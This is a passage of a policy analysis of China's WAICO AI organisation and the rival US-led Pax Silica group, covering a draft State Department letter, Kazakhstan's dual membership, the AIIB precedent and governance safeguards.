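Norms could still spread through models and infrastructure without any delegate voting for them. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model may also take on its built-in limits, the developer's safety tests and the advice of the engineers who install it. On Blablová's account, a critic who reads only WAICO's declarations would miss the more important documents, such as purchase contracts and course materials.

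This seems closer to what China has announced, since its offers so far are mostly training, centres and technology. But it makes WAICO less important. If governments would have agreed the same projects between themselves anyway, a country that stays out of WAICO avoids the formal association but is still exposed to the same influence. WAICO adds to that influence only if it makes such deals larger, easier to arrange or harder to refuse.

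Blablová also sees a possible benefit in WAICO, which could encourage the developers of some leading Chinese models to test them more rigorously. These models resist misuse less well than comparable Western ones, so members that use them would have good reason to ask for such testing. Because China has a record of putting politics into safety tests, members would also have to check what the tests measure.

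### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The American response began before WAICO existed. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The group aims to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals, and to reduce its members' reliance on China. At its second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration that most later reports call the AI Opportunity Statement. It urges governments to treat AI as an opportunity rather than primarily as something to restrict.

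At the same meeting, Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "so-called World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He named it alongside the UN as part of a "myth" of global AI governance. He argued that private companies and free-market partners would outdo any state-directed rival. Like Kratsios's rejection of global governance, his argument contains little that is specific to WAICO.

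| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2026 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Countries, August 2026 | 38 | 25 | 35 |
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement |
| Main subject | Training, access to AI, governance | Supplies of minerals, chips and AI models | Regulation that favours innovation |
| Main attraction | Courses and joint projects | Shared investment opportunities | Alignment with Washington |

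In August, Reuters described a more specific objection in an internal State Department draft of a letter intended for the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft urged them to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It said membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

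The draft letter names neither China nor WAICO, but an unnamed American official made the target fairly clear, telling Reuters it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology group while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The draft was undated, and the State Department refused to comment. The department had still not sent the letter when The Next Web reported on it later that month, so it is best read as evidence of what some officials wanted, not as settled policy.

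The officials' concern is reasonable if Pax Silica's members share sensitive information. A member could give Beijing its partners' plans for chip controls or mineral stockpiles, or Chinese spies with better access to its officials could obtain them. A group can also lose its purpose if members accept its investments while helping the rival it was meant to guard against.

But WAICO membership is a poor measure of that danger. A member that sends ten civil servants on a course in Shanghai gains no new secrets to pass on, while a non-member may run its government on Chinese servers, which is a much greater risk to its partners. Pax Silica could deal with the danger directly by limiting who sees sensitive plans, checking where controlled chips end up, and requiring its own members to protect the systems that hold shared information.

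The draft may not apply to WAICO, because its wording covers only groups that duplicate Pax Silica and whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica's. Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, whereas WAICO's first priority is training, and according to CCTV, WAICO members remain free to work with others. A conflict could develop if WAICO required members to oppose export controls, which Pax Silica is meant to support. No such requirement is public, although Xi attacked broad uses of national security at the conference where he announced WAICO's creation.

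Chinese commentators used the letter to accuse Washington of building blocs. Li Yong of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies told the Global Times that the United States wanted to draw a "digital curtain" and split the world market in two. The charge fits the draft, which asked countries to choose, better than it fits Pax Silica's existing rules. But China's claim to stand above blocs is weaker than Li suggests, because a group can act as a bloc without forbidding outside ties if its members regularly support the host at the UN. Blablová expects China to use WAICO this way.

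### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO when Reuters reported on the draft. American officials had celebrated the country in June as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia, largely because of its reserves of critical minerals. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, which Reuters says caused alarm in Washington.

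Kazakhstan has done more than sign up to WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev travelled to Shanghai, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. He also praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution. The American official quoted by Reuters could reasonably question how far Kazakhstan shares Pax Silica's aim of relying less on China.

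Kazakhstan has good reasons to want both. It borders China and Russia, which are members of WAICO, and sells minerals that the United States wants to buy from somewhere other than China. American investment would give it another customer and more bargaining power with its neighbours. An ultimatum could take that bargaining power away. If Kazakhstan chose WAICO, the United States would lose a source of minerals, and Kazakhstan would depend more on China.

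Pax Silica could keep Kazakhstan as a mineral supplier without sharing its more sensitive plans, so that the country's access matches the risk. A WAICO office in Kazakhstan would be a reason for closer checks if its staff worked with government data or helped choose suppliers, but it would matter much less if it only organised courses.

Other governments have made similar calculations. Okolo reported in January that Malaysia wanted to work with both the United States and China on AI, and Malaysia became a founding member of WAICO in July. A strict rule against belonging to both groups might keep a close American ally such as Japan out of WAICO, but Japan had shown no sign of joining. The rule would mainly affect countries between the two powers, many of which have less to lose than Japan from worse relations with the United States.

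### Competing inside multilateral bodies

In May 2026, two months before WAICO's founding, Wong and Fedasiuk argued that the United States should compete with China inside multilateral bodies. They think it would be short-sighted for Washington to stand aside while the rules are still undecided, because a country that sets standards can give its companies a lasting advantage. They also reject the common American view that any international involvement limits sovereignty, and they expect China to gain goodwill abroad by taking part.

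Their argument applies most directly to bodies where the United States already has a vote, such as the ITU, or can send experts, as in SC 42. It applies less well to WAICO. An American delegate in Shanghai could object to a bad text, but American membership would also give a Chinese-led organisation much of the legitimacy it lacks. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on how easily the delegate could block the text.

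The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed and based in Beijing, is a precedent. In 2015 the Obama administration discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France and Australia joined anyway. They could at least read the bank's charter, which set out each member's votes. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. The European members accepted this in return for a say in the bank's lending rules.

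WAICO offers European governments less reason to join. A development bank needs lending rules that satisfy investors, and European governments had money and experience to bargain with. A training organisation can manage without that money and experience. A government that doubts WAICO could start with a smaller commitment by asking for observer status, if the agreement allows it. An observer could read documents and attend meetings without endorsing the organisation. The United States could meanwhile compete for members' attention by funding its own courses, which nobody in Shanghai could block.

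### Rules that would weaken the objections

China could answer much of the criticism through WAICO's rules, because the critics' fears depend heavily on how the organisation makes decisions, spends money and chooses staff.

| Security objection | Rule that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| WAICO spreads surveillance and censorship | It publishes its course materials and the suppliers it introduces, and arranges no sales of policing or internet-filtering systems |
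| China captures technical standards | It sends drafts to ISO, IEC or the ITU instead of adopting its own, and names the author of each proposal |
| Members come to depend on Chinese suppliers | It buys through open tenders, and no country pays more than a fixed share of the budget |
| Its texts undermine export controls | Membership leaves national security measures unaffected, and political statements need every member's consent |

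Equal votes would limit China's influence less than they appear to. CCTV said that WAICO would respect the sovereign equality of its members, which may mean one vote each. But a government whose weather warnings depend on Chinese software might vote with China without being asked. Requiring consensus would let Brazil or Vietnam block a text they disliked, but it would also let Myanmar's military government block a rule on privacy.

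Funding is harder to fix. If China paid for nearly everything, it could end any programme it disliked, whatever the voting rules were. The UN limits any one country's share of its regular budget to 22 per cent, partly to avoid this problem. A similar limit at WAICO would probably mean a much smaller organisation, since members such as Lesotho and Togo can't make up the difference. As a compromise, China could pay more but commit the money several years ahead, and an elected committee could decide how to spend it.

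The secretariat needs protection from the host government. The UN Charter bars UN staff from taking instructions from any government, and WAICO could adopt the same rule. But the rule would conflict with Chinese staff members' duties under the National Intelligence Law. China has also shown that an international post gives its citizens little protection. In 2018 it detained Meng Hongwei, then president of Interpol, during a visit home, and Interpol received his resignation soon afterwards.

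WAICO could reduce this risk by recruiting openly from all its members, putting people from several countries in charge of sensitive records, and collecting little sensitive data. The Beijing bank's experience suggests that voting rules alone would not reassure people. In 2023 its Canadian head of communications, Bob Pickard, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied it and an internal review found no evidence of this, but Canada suspended its dealings with it. A review by outsiders would have been more convincing, and WAICO could provide for outside reviews before it hires most of its staff.
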